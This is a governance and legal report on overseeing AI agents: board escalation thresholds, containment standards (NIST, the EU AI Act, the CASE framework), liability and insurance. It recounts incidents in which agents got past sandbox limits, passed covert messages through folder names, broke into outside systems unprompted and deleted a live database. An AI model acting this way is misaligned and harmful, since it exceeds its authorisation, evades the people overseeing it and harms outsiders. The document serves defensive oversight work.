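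The group also raises weaknesses that matter in either case. The committee's members are all part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. The conditions required a second such director within a year, but OpenAI had not named one by September. A part-time committee without staff depends heavily on what the company chooses to tell it. It also depends on the teams that assess the models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded one such team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

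Investigators may find out who knew what. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that the state has served a subpoena on the company, a year after approving its reorganisation. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) urges investigators to look at management's decisions, because talk of "rogue" agents directs attention to the model. That is good advice for a board too, since people made the decision on 27 June.

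### Escalation thresholds for the maintenance agent

*The Board's Role in an AI Incident* (Brown, 2026), an NACD article by a security adviser at Microsoft, recommends that boards document the thresholds at which staff must escalate, so that nobody overlooks an ambiguous failure. It also recommends rehearsing these thresholds in a tabletop exercise and giving one committee, with enough authority and technical expertise, clear ownership of AI incidents. Brown expects people to ask a board "Why was this system allowed to act this way?" rather than how quickly it responded.

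On 27 June, OpenAI's staff judged the activity acceptable, so a rule such as "report serious incidents" would have changed nothing. A useful threshold describes an event that staff can recognise without first deciding how serious it is. The invoicing company could use these:

| | Stays with the owner | Goes to the CISO | Reaches the board the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | A limit blocks the agent | The agent gets past a limit, or the same limit blocks it three times in a week | The agent does anything unauthorised to an outsider, even if it does no damage |
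| Mistakes within its access | One customer loses service for less than an hour | Several customers lose service, or one does for longer | Most customers lose service for four hours, or the agent loses or exposes customer data |
| Stopping | The agent stops when told | Stopping takes longer than the company's target | Nobody can confirm that the agent has stopped |
| Decisions | The owner changes tasks within the limits | The owner asks for wider limits | Anyone lets the agent keep running after it has got past a limit |

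The numbers are only examples, and each company has to choose its own. In the slow-invoices ticket, the owner deals with a blocked attempt to restart the wrong server. If the agent gets into a repository it should not be able to open, the CISO hears about it. If it uses a password from that repository to log in to a supplier's system, the board hears the same day, even if the agent only looked around.

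The last row would have applied on 27 June. Staff could still have let the test continue, but they would have had to tell a director.

This would probably not overload the board with reports. Anthropic's upper limits for Claude Mythos Preview, which allow a rough estimate, are one circumvented restriction in 10,000 responses and one unauthorised data transfer in 500,000. If the maintenance agent handles 20 tickets a day and produces 100 responses for each, it produces 2,000 responses a day. At those upper limits, it would circumvent a restriction once every five days and make an unauthorised transfer once every 250 days. The CISO would get a report about once a week, and the board would get one or two a year.

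If the company ran 50 such agents, the board could get a call every five days. The board would do better to ask why the company runs so many agents it can't control than to raise the threshold.

The CISO should call the chair of the audit committee without going through the head of customer support. Telukunta and colleagues describe a similar device from cybernetics, the algedonic channel, which carries a severe warning past the management hierarchy to whoever is accountable. The executive in charge should still run the response. The chair should ask whether the agent has stopped and whether the company has warned the people the agent harmed, and call the committee together if the answers are poor.

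Ordinary staff and internal auditors need the same direct route to the board's safety committee, in case the CISO or another executive is the obstacle. According to the *New York Times* report that Marcus quotes, the two OpenAI employees who had complained about poor monitoring said the company introduced no new security protocols in response. A direct route would have given them someone else to tell.

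### Directors' legal duty

Directors also have a legal reason to set up such reporting. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts developed directors' duty of oversight in *Caremark* and later cases. Shareholders sue over breaches of this duty on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to outsiders harmed by its AI agents.

*Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) describes two ways directors can breach the duty. They can fail to set up a reasonable reporting system, or they can have one and consciously ignore it or its warnings, known as red flags. In both cases the plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just a careless or mistaken decision.

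Few plaintiffs can show this. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes a Delaware judge, Chancellor Allen, who called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. In August 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed one concerning Boeing. A panel had blown out of a Boeing aircraft over Portland, Oregon, in January 2024 because workers had removed bolts during a repair and not put them back. Shareholders alleged that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that 95 pages of the complaint described routine reports to the board over three years. The court took those reports as evidence that the directors were doing their job. Some of the supposed red flags were unrelated to the panel, and the board had agreed to slow production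 for safety.

Directors have a duty to set up a reporting system, which counts against avoiding bad news so that they can't be accused of consciously ignoring it. The Boeing decision also gives them less reason to avoid it, because the judge refused to let shareholders use thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. Directors who can show that they heard of a problem and slowed things down are in a fairly strong position.

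The duty still has some force. An earlier case against Boeing's board over safety survived the first stage and ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind. In July 2025, Meta shareholders took an $8 billion claim to trial, perhaps the first of this type against a public company's director to get that far, according to Yehonatan Shiman on Columbia Law School's blog. Courts have also extended the duty to new kinds of failure. Mills describes a recent ruling that it may cover how directors and officers respond to allegations of sexual misconduct at work. Officers owe the duty too, so executives who fail to act on a warning or pass it on could face a claim.

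*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI as of May 2026. Meson (2026), a lawyer at an investment bank, calls the decision to deploy or build AI "a Caremark event" in itself. But *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) argues that the standard is still bad faith and that AI only changes how directors show their good faith. Matera's view fits the Boeing decision better, but Meson's is useful as practical advice because a board can most easily insist on proper reporting before an agent goes live.

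The law firms Fenwick (2026) and Akin, in *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, add that the duty matters most where AI is a mission-critical risk, and that separate checks in each department don't give a board the company-wide view it needs. The maintenance agent is probably such a risk, because it can take the company's only product offline.

AI can also affect the reporting itself. Matera notes that algorithms increasingly determine which risks people see. Hugging Face's automated triage failed to raise the severity of its alerts, and a board that depends on such a system may receive a reassuring but mistaken report from people who believe it. The invoicing company's auditors should therefore check a sample of the alerts that automated triage dismissed.

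The legal standard is low enough that a board can meet it and still oversee its agents badly. It lets directors take business risks but not break the law. The invoicing company's board may accept a few short outages, but it may not knowingly keep running an agent that occasionally breaks into a supplier's systems, even if it thinks the agent's repairs justify the break-ins.

### Do directors know enough?

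Many directors can't judge whether a sandbox is secure, but Gecht says that not every director needs to be highly technical as long as the board as a whole knows enough. Sandlin and colleagues ask for slightly more. They want every director to have a basic knowledge of AI, and they want boards to verify the credentials of any director who claims expertise.

A director needs no technical knowledge to ask whether the company has warned the supplier, or why the person who wants the agent back is also approving its return. Lacking that knowledge matters more when management offers a technical reassurance, such as "it's only a test". OpenAI's own specialists misjudged that on 27 June, so a retired finance director could hardly be expected to do better alone. The committee should be able to hire an outside expert who reports to it and not to the CISO.

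Expertise also helps little without information. A computer scientist chairs OpenAI's committee, but his expertise could not have helped if nobody told him about the message board.

### Will staff go around the rules?

Oswal and Cadeddu warn that central approval can drive staff to run agents without registering them. Sandlin and colleagues describe "shadow AI" that employees add to existing software without going through purchasing. In the NACD survey, only 21% of respondents' boards had audited where their company used AI.

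The company can reduce this danger by separating registration from approval. Registering an agent should take a few minutes and require only a name, an owner and a purpose. An agent that only reads internal documents could then start at once with standard limits. The CISO's team would review agents that can change live systems, spend money or contact outsiders. The company would issue credentials only to registered agents, which would give staff a reason to register them.

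This won't catch an employee who gives an agent their own login, so the company still has to search for unlisted agents. It should respond to a first discovery by registering the agent, since punishing people who admit to having one would lead others to hide theirs. An agent approved through the quick route may also start with read-only access and gain other permissions one at a time, so each new permission should trigger a fresh check of whether the agent still belongs in the low-risk group.

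Telukunta and colleagues cite simulations in which companies with more mature governance had fewer uncontrolled agents. But a simulation can't show how real employees would react to a slow approval process. A company can check this by tracking how long approvals take and how many unregistered agents each search finds. If both rise together, slow approvals are probably part of the cause.

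## What do the proposed containment standards require?

As of December 2026, NIST has not yet finished a standard for AI agents that a board could use to check its CISO's limits. Companies can instead refer to voluntary guidelines, a general management standard, and a European law whose oversight duties cover only some uses.

### Date, status and legal force

NIST has started several projects on agents, but none of them specifies what an operator should do. In January 2026 it asked companies and researchers how to secure agents and how to test that security. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which followed on 17 February, combines voluntary guidelines for industry bodies, support for open protocols between agents, and research on agent identity.

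NIST's control overlays are more likely to produce exact requirements. NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which American federal agencies have to follow. An overlay selects controls from that catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single agents and groups of agents among its planned uses, but by 20 October it listed only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI as released. In January, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) had placed the agent volume last of five and given 2027 as the expected completion date for the series. NIST says organisations will be free to adopt as much or as little of it as they like.

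An executive order of 29 September told federal departments to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term in the new title doesn't refer to a more powerful technology.

The most useful American document so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that use such agents.

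| Document | Issuer and date | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information on agent security | NIST, January 2026 | Comments closed in March | None |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST, February 2026 | Under way | None; its guidelines are voluntary |
| Control overlays for agents | NIST, concept paper August 2025 | Planned for 2027 | Voluntary for companies |
| Key practices for incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Version 1.0 | Voluntary |
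| Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Six cyber agencies from five countries, May 2026 | Final | Advice |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP, a software-security non-profit, December 2025 | Final | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Two international standards bodies, December 2023 | Final; auditors can certify companies | Voluntary unless a contract requires it |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, January 2026 | Final | Voluntary |
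| AI Act | European Union, 2024 | Takes effect in stages | Binding |

OWASP's Top 10 and ISO/IEC 42001 are hard to compare with the rest. OWASP's Top 10 is a list of risks with suggested defences. For example, against failures that spread from agent to agent, it recommends limiting in advance how much damage one failure can do. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, including who is responsible and how it reviews risks. A certificate shows that the company has such a management system, so a company with a weak firewall could still hold one.

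NIST has also been preparing the vocabulary for later standards. On 9 November it released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against those attacks (NIST, 2026), with comments open until 18 December. It also continued its series of posts on agent identity with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

### What European law requires, and when

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or assess credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that a person can override their output or interrupt them with a stop button. Article 12 requires automatic logging throughout a system's life. Under Article 26, operators (which the law calls deployers) must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority,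 and keep the logs for at least six months.

The invoicing company's maintenance agent is probably not high-risk, because repairing software is not on the law's list of uses. If the company had the same agent sort job applications, these duties would probably apply.

Telukunta and colleagues say regulators can enforce Article 14 from August 2026, the date in the original law. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An operator with a high-risk agent should confirm which date now applies.

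### Six controls compared

The CASE framework by Telukunta and colleagues has no official standing, but it is more specific than most of the official documents.

| | NIST, NSA and CISA | Singapore's framework | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | CASE framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Manage credentials | Extend identity management to agents, with someone accountable for each | General cybersecurity duty | A cryptographic identity for each agent; no shared credentials |
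| Least privilege | Only the access the task needs | Limit each agent's tools and enforce the limit | General cybersecurity duty | Check the agent's credential on every call |
| Isolation and outbound access | Single-use machines; a strict list of allowed destinations "where possible"; a monitored gateway | Contained environments with limited network access for risky tasks | General cybersecurity duty | One gateway for all tools and data; separate groups of agents |
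| Logging | Collect, keep and analyse evidence | Log activity, starting with the riskiest | Automatic logs; operators keep them for six months | Signed records that link each action to its purpose |
| Shutdown control | A way to block or end activity rapidly | A kill switch that the agent can't tamper with | A stop button or similar | Switches for one group or all agents; timed drills every quarter |
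| Testing | Attack the controls before relying on them; run drills | Keep testing after launch | Test against measures set in advance | Stop agents and feed them false tool results on purpose |

A requirement is testable if two inspectors with the same evidence would agree on whether a company had met it. "Only the access the task needs" is not testable, because the inspectors could disagree about what the task needs. The six cyber agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks has the same weakness. China's industry ministry advises operators not to let agents use administrator privileges, which is testable because anyone with access to the account settings can check it.

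The American list of allowed destinations is nearly testable, because an inspector can try to open an unlisted address from the agent's machine and see whether it fails. But "where possible" lets a company decide that a list wasn't possible, and "rapidly" sets no maximum time to stop.

Singapore's kill switch recommendation can also be tested. A case study that applies the framework to OpenClaw recommends putting the switch on a separate system. In an isolated copy of its systems, a company can give an agent full control of the agent's machine and check whether the switch still works. The framework's advice on identity is partly testable, because an inspector can check whether each agent has an accountable person but not whether that person pays attention.

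Under the AI Act, an inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button and keeps logs. But Article 14 sets no limit on how long the button may take to stop the system, and a company could keep six months of logs that don't record what the agent did. OWASP's cap on damage becomes testable once a company chooses a number. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor tests the management process, but the company largely decides which technical limits to set as a result.

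### Who has to apply least privilege?

Several companies may help limit one agent's access. The agent's developer should grant permissions for the current task rather than permanently, check access before each tool call, and limit the rate of calls so that repeated attempts to gain more access are easier to notice.

The deployer adapts those permissions to its own business. It decides which actions need fresh authorisation and makes sure the agent doesn't run with broad rights over the host machine. The cloud platform supplies isolated environments that restrict access to files and the network. Without them, the deployer's settings may have no effect. Whoever controls the finished product should enforce the isolation. This is the developer if it sells the agent as a complete service; otherwise, the deployer and the cloud platform share the task.

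Each of the three companies could have prevented the loss of PocketOS's database. Cursor could have checked the deletion before running it, PocketOS could have kept the token out of a file the agent could read, and Railway could have limited the token to web addresses. Dividing the work gives three chances to stop a mistake, but it also lets each company assume that another has done the work.

The invoicing company has fewer others to rely on. It built its own agent, so it has the duties of both developer and deployer.

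### Timed drills in the CASE framework

CASE stands for the four fields that Telukunta and colleagues draw on. They apply control theory to a single agent, the study of complex adaptive systems to groups of agents, supervisory cybernetics to the people overseeing the agents, and engineering operations to large numbers of agents in daily use.

The proposed standards require companies to name people who have the right to stop one group of agents or all of them. Staff must practise doing this every quarter and record how long it takes, because a common weakness of shutdown controls is that a company may never have used them.

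The invoicing company could run such a drill by having a harmless agent contact a forbidden test server every two seconds. It would time the drill from the first contact to the last, to measure how long the agent took to stop and not just how fast someone pressed a button. If that took six minutes, the agent would have made about 180 forbidden calls. The measured time would still be optimistic, because the practice agent doesn't resist or leave programs running elsewhere.

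The framework sets no maximum time, so a company that took two hours in every quarterly drill would comply. Its scoring guide is also less strict than its list of controls, since the second-highest score requires only annual drills.

The scoring works as follows. A company gets between 0 and 1 in each of the four areas, depending on how many of the listed controls it can document. The overall score is

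0.6 × the lowest score + 0.4 × the average of all four.

In Telukunta and colleagues' example, a company scores 0.75 for single agents, 0.25 for groups, 0.50 for human oversight and 0.75 for operations. The average is about 0.56, but the overall score is only 0.375 because the lowest score has a weight of 0.6 and the average a weight of 0.4. Raising the score for groups to 0.50 would lift the overall score to 0.55, while the same improvement for single agents would lift it only to 0.40, so the company should work on its weakest area first. Giving extra weight to the weakest area is sensible for containment, where an agent needs only one way out, but the figure of 0.6 was chosen rather than measured.

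Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 companies' publicly described uses of agents, and all scored below 0.25, in the lowest band. None documented any control over how agents affect one another. These results may partly reflect what companies publish, because the researchers counted undocumented controls as absent. But companies also had few such controls to buy, since none of the 22 agent-management tools the researchers examined fully covered this area and only three covered part of it.

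### Would the requirements have stopped the 2026 attacks?

| What happened | Requirement that could have blocked it | Where it appears | Why it might have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents left files in Artifactory with a shared credential | Separate credentials with only the rights the task needs | Singapore's framework; CASE | Agents could still pass messages in folder names |
| The agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Map and restrict indirect routes for communication | NIST, NSA and CISA | Someone had to recognise Artifactory as a route |
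| OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June | Responses agreed in advance, with automatic enforcement | NIST, NSA and CISA | Someone had to foresee the situation |
| Anthropic's "offline" test machines were online | Test the boundary before use | NIST, NSA and CISA | Someone might have tested a different machine |
| AISI's agents attacked people over an open connection | A list of allowed destinations | NIST, NSA and CISA | AISI wanted open access, so "where possible" could have excused it |
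| PocketOS's agent deleted the live database | A person's approval for high-consequence actions | CASE | The approver might have misread the request |

The American practices do well in this comparison partly because the agencies wrote them after the attacks. Singapore's framework and the six agencies' guidance are a fairer test, since both came out before OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another on 12 May. Both recommended least privilege, which would have ruled out the shared credential behind the first message board.

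OpenAI could also have followed the rule on allowed destinations exactly and still failed, because Artifactory was an approved destination. Two other recommendations in the American practices matter more here, which are to map unauthorised communication across internal and external systems and to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. A company that took the second seriously would have assumed that its agents would try to escape through Artifactory.

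Clear written limits, which the American practices also recommend, would have been weaker protection, to judge by how Mythos 5 behaved in AISI's replay.

The Cline attack largely falls outside the American practices because NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" actions that break the operator's limits, and they count an action that follows from prompt injection as instructed. The distinction helps investigators separate a model's own misbehaviour from an attacker's. But an operator may not know at first which one it faces, so it should use the same stopping procedure for both. OWASP's list covers both hijacked and rogue agents.

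None of the guidance for operators would have helped much inside Hugging Face, where long-established access and credential rules already covered the misplaced account and leaked credentials.

### Should containment be mandatory?

The attack on Hugging Face supports the view that existing security standards are enough if companies apply them. The six cyber agencies want agents governed within existing frameworks. NIST, NSA and CISA tie their practices to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, though they accept that autonomous agents raise new problems. Britain's NCSC has found that good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. On this view, money spent on a new certificate would be better spent on removing old passwords.

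*NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) argues that existing standards are a useful base but leave three gaps. The standards assume that software behaves predictably and has a fixed set of weak points. They don't specify whose instructions prevail when a user, a developer and another agent disagree. They also allow each part of a system to be approved separately, even though agents that are safe alone may cause harm together. Mallah wrote the response in March for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI. Four months later, OpenAI's agents provided a strong example of the third gap.

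Mallah wants assessors with no commercial interest in the system, permissions that expire unless someone renews them, and monitors that can shut an agent down without waiting for approval. Containment would have levels, as in biological laboratories, with more independent barriers around more dangerous agents. Clearer liability and minimum requirements in government contracts would push companies to comply. Covino and colleagues would go further for high-stakes uses and require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

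Most of the steps in the 2026 attacks had a known remedy, but companies may not apply known controls unless they are forced to. In the EMA survey, only about a third of companies applied least privilege to their agents, although the principle is far older than AI agents. This is a good reason to make some controls compulsory, but a weaker reason to invent new ones.

An assessor could certify a boundary more easily than a model's behaviour. The provider may replace the model, and, as Mallah points out, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A firewall either refuses a connection or doesn't, however the model behaves. But a certificate would not have revealed the previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents found in Artifactory. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies can't contain what they can't see, and that detection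 has fallen behind what agents can do. Any certificate should therefore also cover whether the company notices a breach and how fast it stops one.

Detailed rules would go out of date quickly. Mallah warns that guidelines based on today's systems will be obsolete by the time they take effect, and NIST's agent overlays are an example. A legal limit on the time taken to stop an agent would last longer than a rule naming a particular kind of sandbox, because companies could change their methods as agents improve.

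The case for compulsory outside checks is strongest for organisations that give agents hacking tasks or run agents that could harm many outsiders, because those outsiders never agreed to the risk. The cost is harder to justify for a small company whose agents have narrow access. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes a minimum for such firms that includes a register of agents, named business and technical owners, a permission model, an audit trail and a kill switch. It also suggests a one-page charter for each agent, listing what it may do, what it must not do and how to shut it down. The framework hasn't been tested in companies, but the invoicing company could write its charter in an afternoon. It should word each limit so that an auditor can try to break it, for example "the agent's credential cannot delete a server" rather than "the agent has appropriate access".

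## Who is liable, what must be disclosed, and will insurance pay?

Suppose the invoicing company's maintenance agent is working on a ticket about slow invoices when it finds an old password. Without being told to, it logs in to a supplier's system and copies a file of the supplier's customer records. The supplier takes the system offline for a day, hires investigators and asks the invoicing company to pay $900,000.

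Little law deals directly with AI agents that act unprompted. The wording of the computer-crime statutes is settled, and so is a California law that removes one defence, but it is not settled how courts would apply older rules to such agents. Most of the published commentary comes from law firms that sell advice on the subject. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic also regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

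### Why computer-crime law fits badly

An employee who knowingly did what the agent did would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking statute. The CFAA's offence of obtaining information requires someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. The invoicing company only intended its agent to fix slow invoices. The agent may have written in its reasoning that it wasn't allowed in, but a court can't convict an agent. A company is often legally responsible for what its employees know and do at work, but it is unclear whether this extends to what its agent "knows".

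Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest a way round this. One provision of the CFAA covers recklessly causing damage, and they argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet could be reckless. But the provision also requires intentional access without authorisation, and recklessness is enough only for the damage.

Their two precedents share a limit, because in both the defendant meant to reach other people's machines. In 1988 Robert Morris released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread through university and military computers, and an appeals court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to cause damage. In a 2021 case, Porsche sent cars a software update that allegedly harmed them by accident. Schneier asks how the attack on Hugging Face differs from the Morris worm. The likely answer is that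 OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter any outside computer.

A prosecutor could still argue wilful blindness, which the US Supreme Court defined in 2011 as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) concludes that intent would be hard to prove if nobody could have expected what the agent did, but easier if the operator had ignored earlier warnings, disabled safeguards or knowingly given the agent too much access.

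The company would therefore probably not be criminally liable for the maintenance agent's first break-in. If the on-call engineer saw the agent was inside the supplier's system and let it carry on, intent would be much easier to prove. A June 2026 executive order directs the Justice Department to prioritise CFAA cases involving AI, but it can't change what prosecutors have to prove.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may leave a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real harm should be an offence.

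The CFAA also lets victims sue. The supplier would usually need to show at least $5,000 of losses within a year. Its investigators' bill would easily exceed that, but it would still have to prove a violation. The same provision bars claims for negligently designed software, so it may protect the provider.

The closest court decision concerns Perplexity's Comet browser, whose agent shopped in Amazon accounts with the account holders' permission. According to Alston & Bird, a court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction because Amazon had expressly withdrawn its own permission and would probably win on some of its claims. In July 2026 the injunction was on hold during an appeal. The judge applied ordinary access rules to the agent, but Perplexity had meant it to use Amazon, so the case doesn't settle what happens when an agent goes somewhere its operator never intended.

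### Can a company blame the agent?

Since 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself in a California civil case by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it or that others share the blame. The plaintiff still has to prove its case.

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may test this law. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public-interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Its evidence includes OpenAI's decisions to disable cyber safeguards and to set tasks that the agents couldn't solve as intended. LASST wants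 a court order against such practices.

LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI, was not hacked itself, so a judge might dismiss the case without deciding who is liable for an agent's actions. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST says it was injured because its staff spent "dozens of hours" briefing regulators and the public. That argument has some support, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a case against the insurer Aetna. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". Hugging Face would have a simpler claim, but LASST's founder says the company is not acting.

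MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight broke the state's consumer-protection laws. Under those laws, the state may not have to prove criminal intent, but it would have to connect an attack on another company to consumer harm.

### How a supplier would argue negligence

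A supplier that can't prove intent could sue for negligence. It would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and so caused its loss. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that legal experts think such harm becomes easier to call foreseeable as incidents become more common.

Since July 2026, the invoicing company can no longer argue that it knew of no agent that had attacked an outsider unprompted. Its lawyers would reply that the July agents were taking hacking tests with some safeguards turned off. That argument has some merit, but in the Australian gym booking and Anthropic's October cases, agents got round restrictions while doing routine errands.

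American lawyers sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L.

Suppose limiting the agent to one repository costs $2,000 a year, and a break-in would cost an outsider $900,000. If a reasonable company would have put the chance of a break-in at 0.1% a year before July, the expected annual loss was $900, and the company could have defended doing nothing. If news of other companies' incidents has since raised that estimate to 1%, the expected loss is $9,000, and doing nothing looks careless. The percentages are invented and courts seldom do this calculation, but it shows how such news can raise the standard of care.

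The company can't excuse itself by pointing out that most others don't apply least privilege to their agents either. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, an American court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. The supplier could also cite the six cyber agencies, which recommended least privilege in May.

The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. Many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, where nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused such claims from businesses that had lost trade because of a gas leak near Los Angeles. Under that precedent, some neighbours of Mogull's leaking chemical plant would receive no compensation.

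### How contracts divide the loss

Unlike Hugging Face, the supplier has a contract with the company whose agent attacked it. If the contract prohibits unauthorised access, the supplier may only have to show that the access happened, because breach of contract generally doesn't depend on fault. But the contract may also cap what the supplier can recover.

The invoicing company might then try to recover the money from its model provider, but the standard terms for renting a model usually make this difficult. They tend to disclaim any promise that the model will behave correctly, limit the provider's liability to about a year's fees, and make the customer responsible for how it uses the model. If the company pays $60,000 a year in fees and owes the supplier $900,000, it would recover at most $60,000, even if it proved that the model was at fault.

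*Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a guide from the insurer Chubb, advises companies to negotiate indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses) with their vendors and to define who is responsible for testing. A small customer will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

Those terms don't bind the supplier, which could sue the provider as well. The supplier would then have to explain why the model was at fault rather than a repository that contained many old passwords.

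### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly covers software and AI. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The invoicing company could count as a manufacturer even though it built the agent for its own use.

Even so, the directive wouldn't help the supplier, because only individuals can claim. They can recover for injury, for damage to property unless they use it solely for business, and for the loss or corruption of data unless they use it professionally. Someone whose family photos the agent deleted might have a claim. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on fault-based claims over AI, so the supplier would have to rely on its own country's law.

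### Which disclosure deadlines apply?

Most reporting laws assume that the reporting company is the victim, so an operator whose agent is the attacker may fall outside them.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Does it cover an operator whose agent attacked someone else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | Companies with publicly traded shares | A cyber incident that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgement | Only if the incident also endangered systems the operator owns or uses |
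| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that control personal data | A breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours after learning of it | Yes if its own data leaked; unclear for data its agent took |
| EU network-security law (NIS2) | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | A significant incident | A warning in 24 hours, a notification in 72, a final report a month later | Possibly, if the incident affected its own services |
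| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of the largest models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, unless it develops such models |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | A safety incident | 72 hours | No, unless it develops such models |

Under US securities rules, the four-day disclosure period starts when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The rules cover systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so a break-in at a supplier could count if the company's agent attacked a system the company depends on.

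In the example, the supplier has to consider whether to report a breach under the GDPR, because someone copied its customers' records. The invoicing company now holds the copied file, and it is debatable whether it has its own reporting duty. If the agent also exposed invoices that the company handles for its customers, the company must tell those customers without undue delay. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches, so a company should check which version applies.

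NIS2 could apply to a medium-sized invoicing company because online software can count as a cloud service. Harm to other organisations can make an incident significant under NIS2, but the duty to report covers incidents that affect the company's own services, so the company might not have to report a login at a supplier.

California's law may not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Three of its four types of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could dispute whether the attack met each part of that definition.

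European rules for the most capable general-purpose models are broader. The AI Act requires providers of these models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models.

None of these laws clearly sets a deadline for the invoicing company to tell the supplier, though the contract between the two might. A company can also report voluntarily. AISI briefed the authorities on the day it discovered its agents' attacks, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

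### What a cyber policy covers

Cyber policies typically pay for the company's own investigation, repairs and lost business, and many also pay claims by outsiders. But most are written for losses caused by a particular security event, such as a break-in. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) warns that it may be unclear whether an agent qualifies as an attacker or whether its actions were authorised.

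The supplier suffered an obvious break-in, and its insurer would probably treat it as one. It is less clear how the invoicing company's policy applies, because the intruder was the company's own agent. The company should check whether the policy covers claims over attacks that start from its systems, and whether an exclusion for deliberate or criminal acts could apply to an agent's actions.

It may be even harder to claim for a loss like the one at PocketOS, where an agent deleted a database using a working token. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the difficult cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials (Carrier Management, 2026). Some policies cover "system failure" as well as attacks. According to Chubb's guide, whether a policy includes this cover is a common point of dispute in outages.

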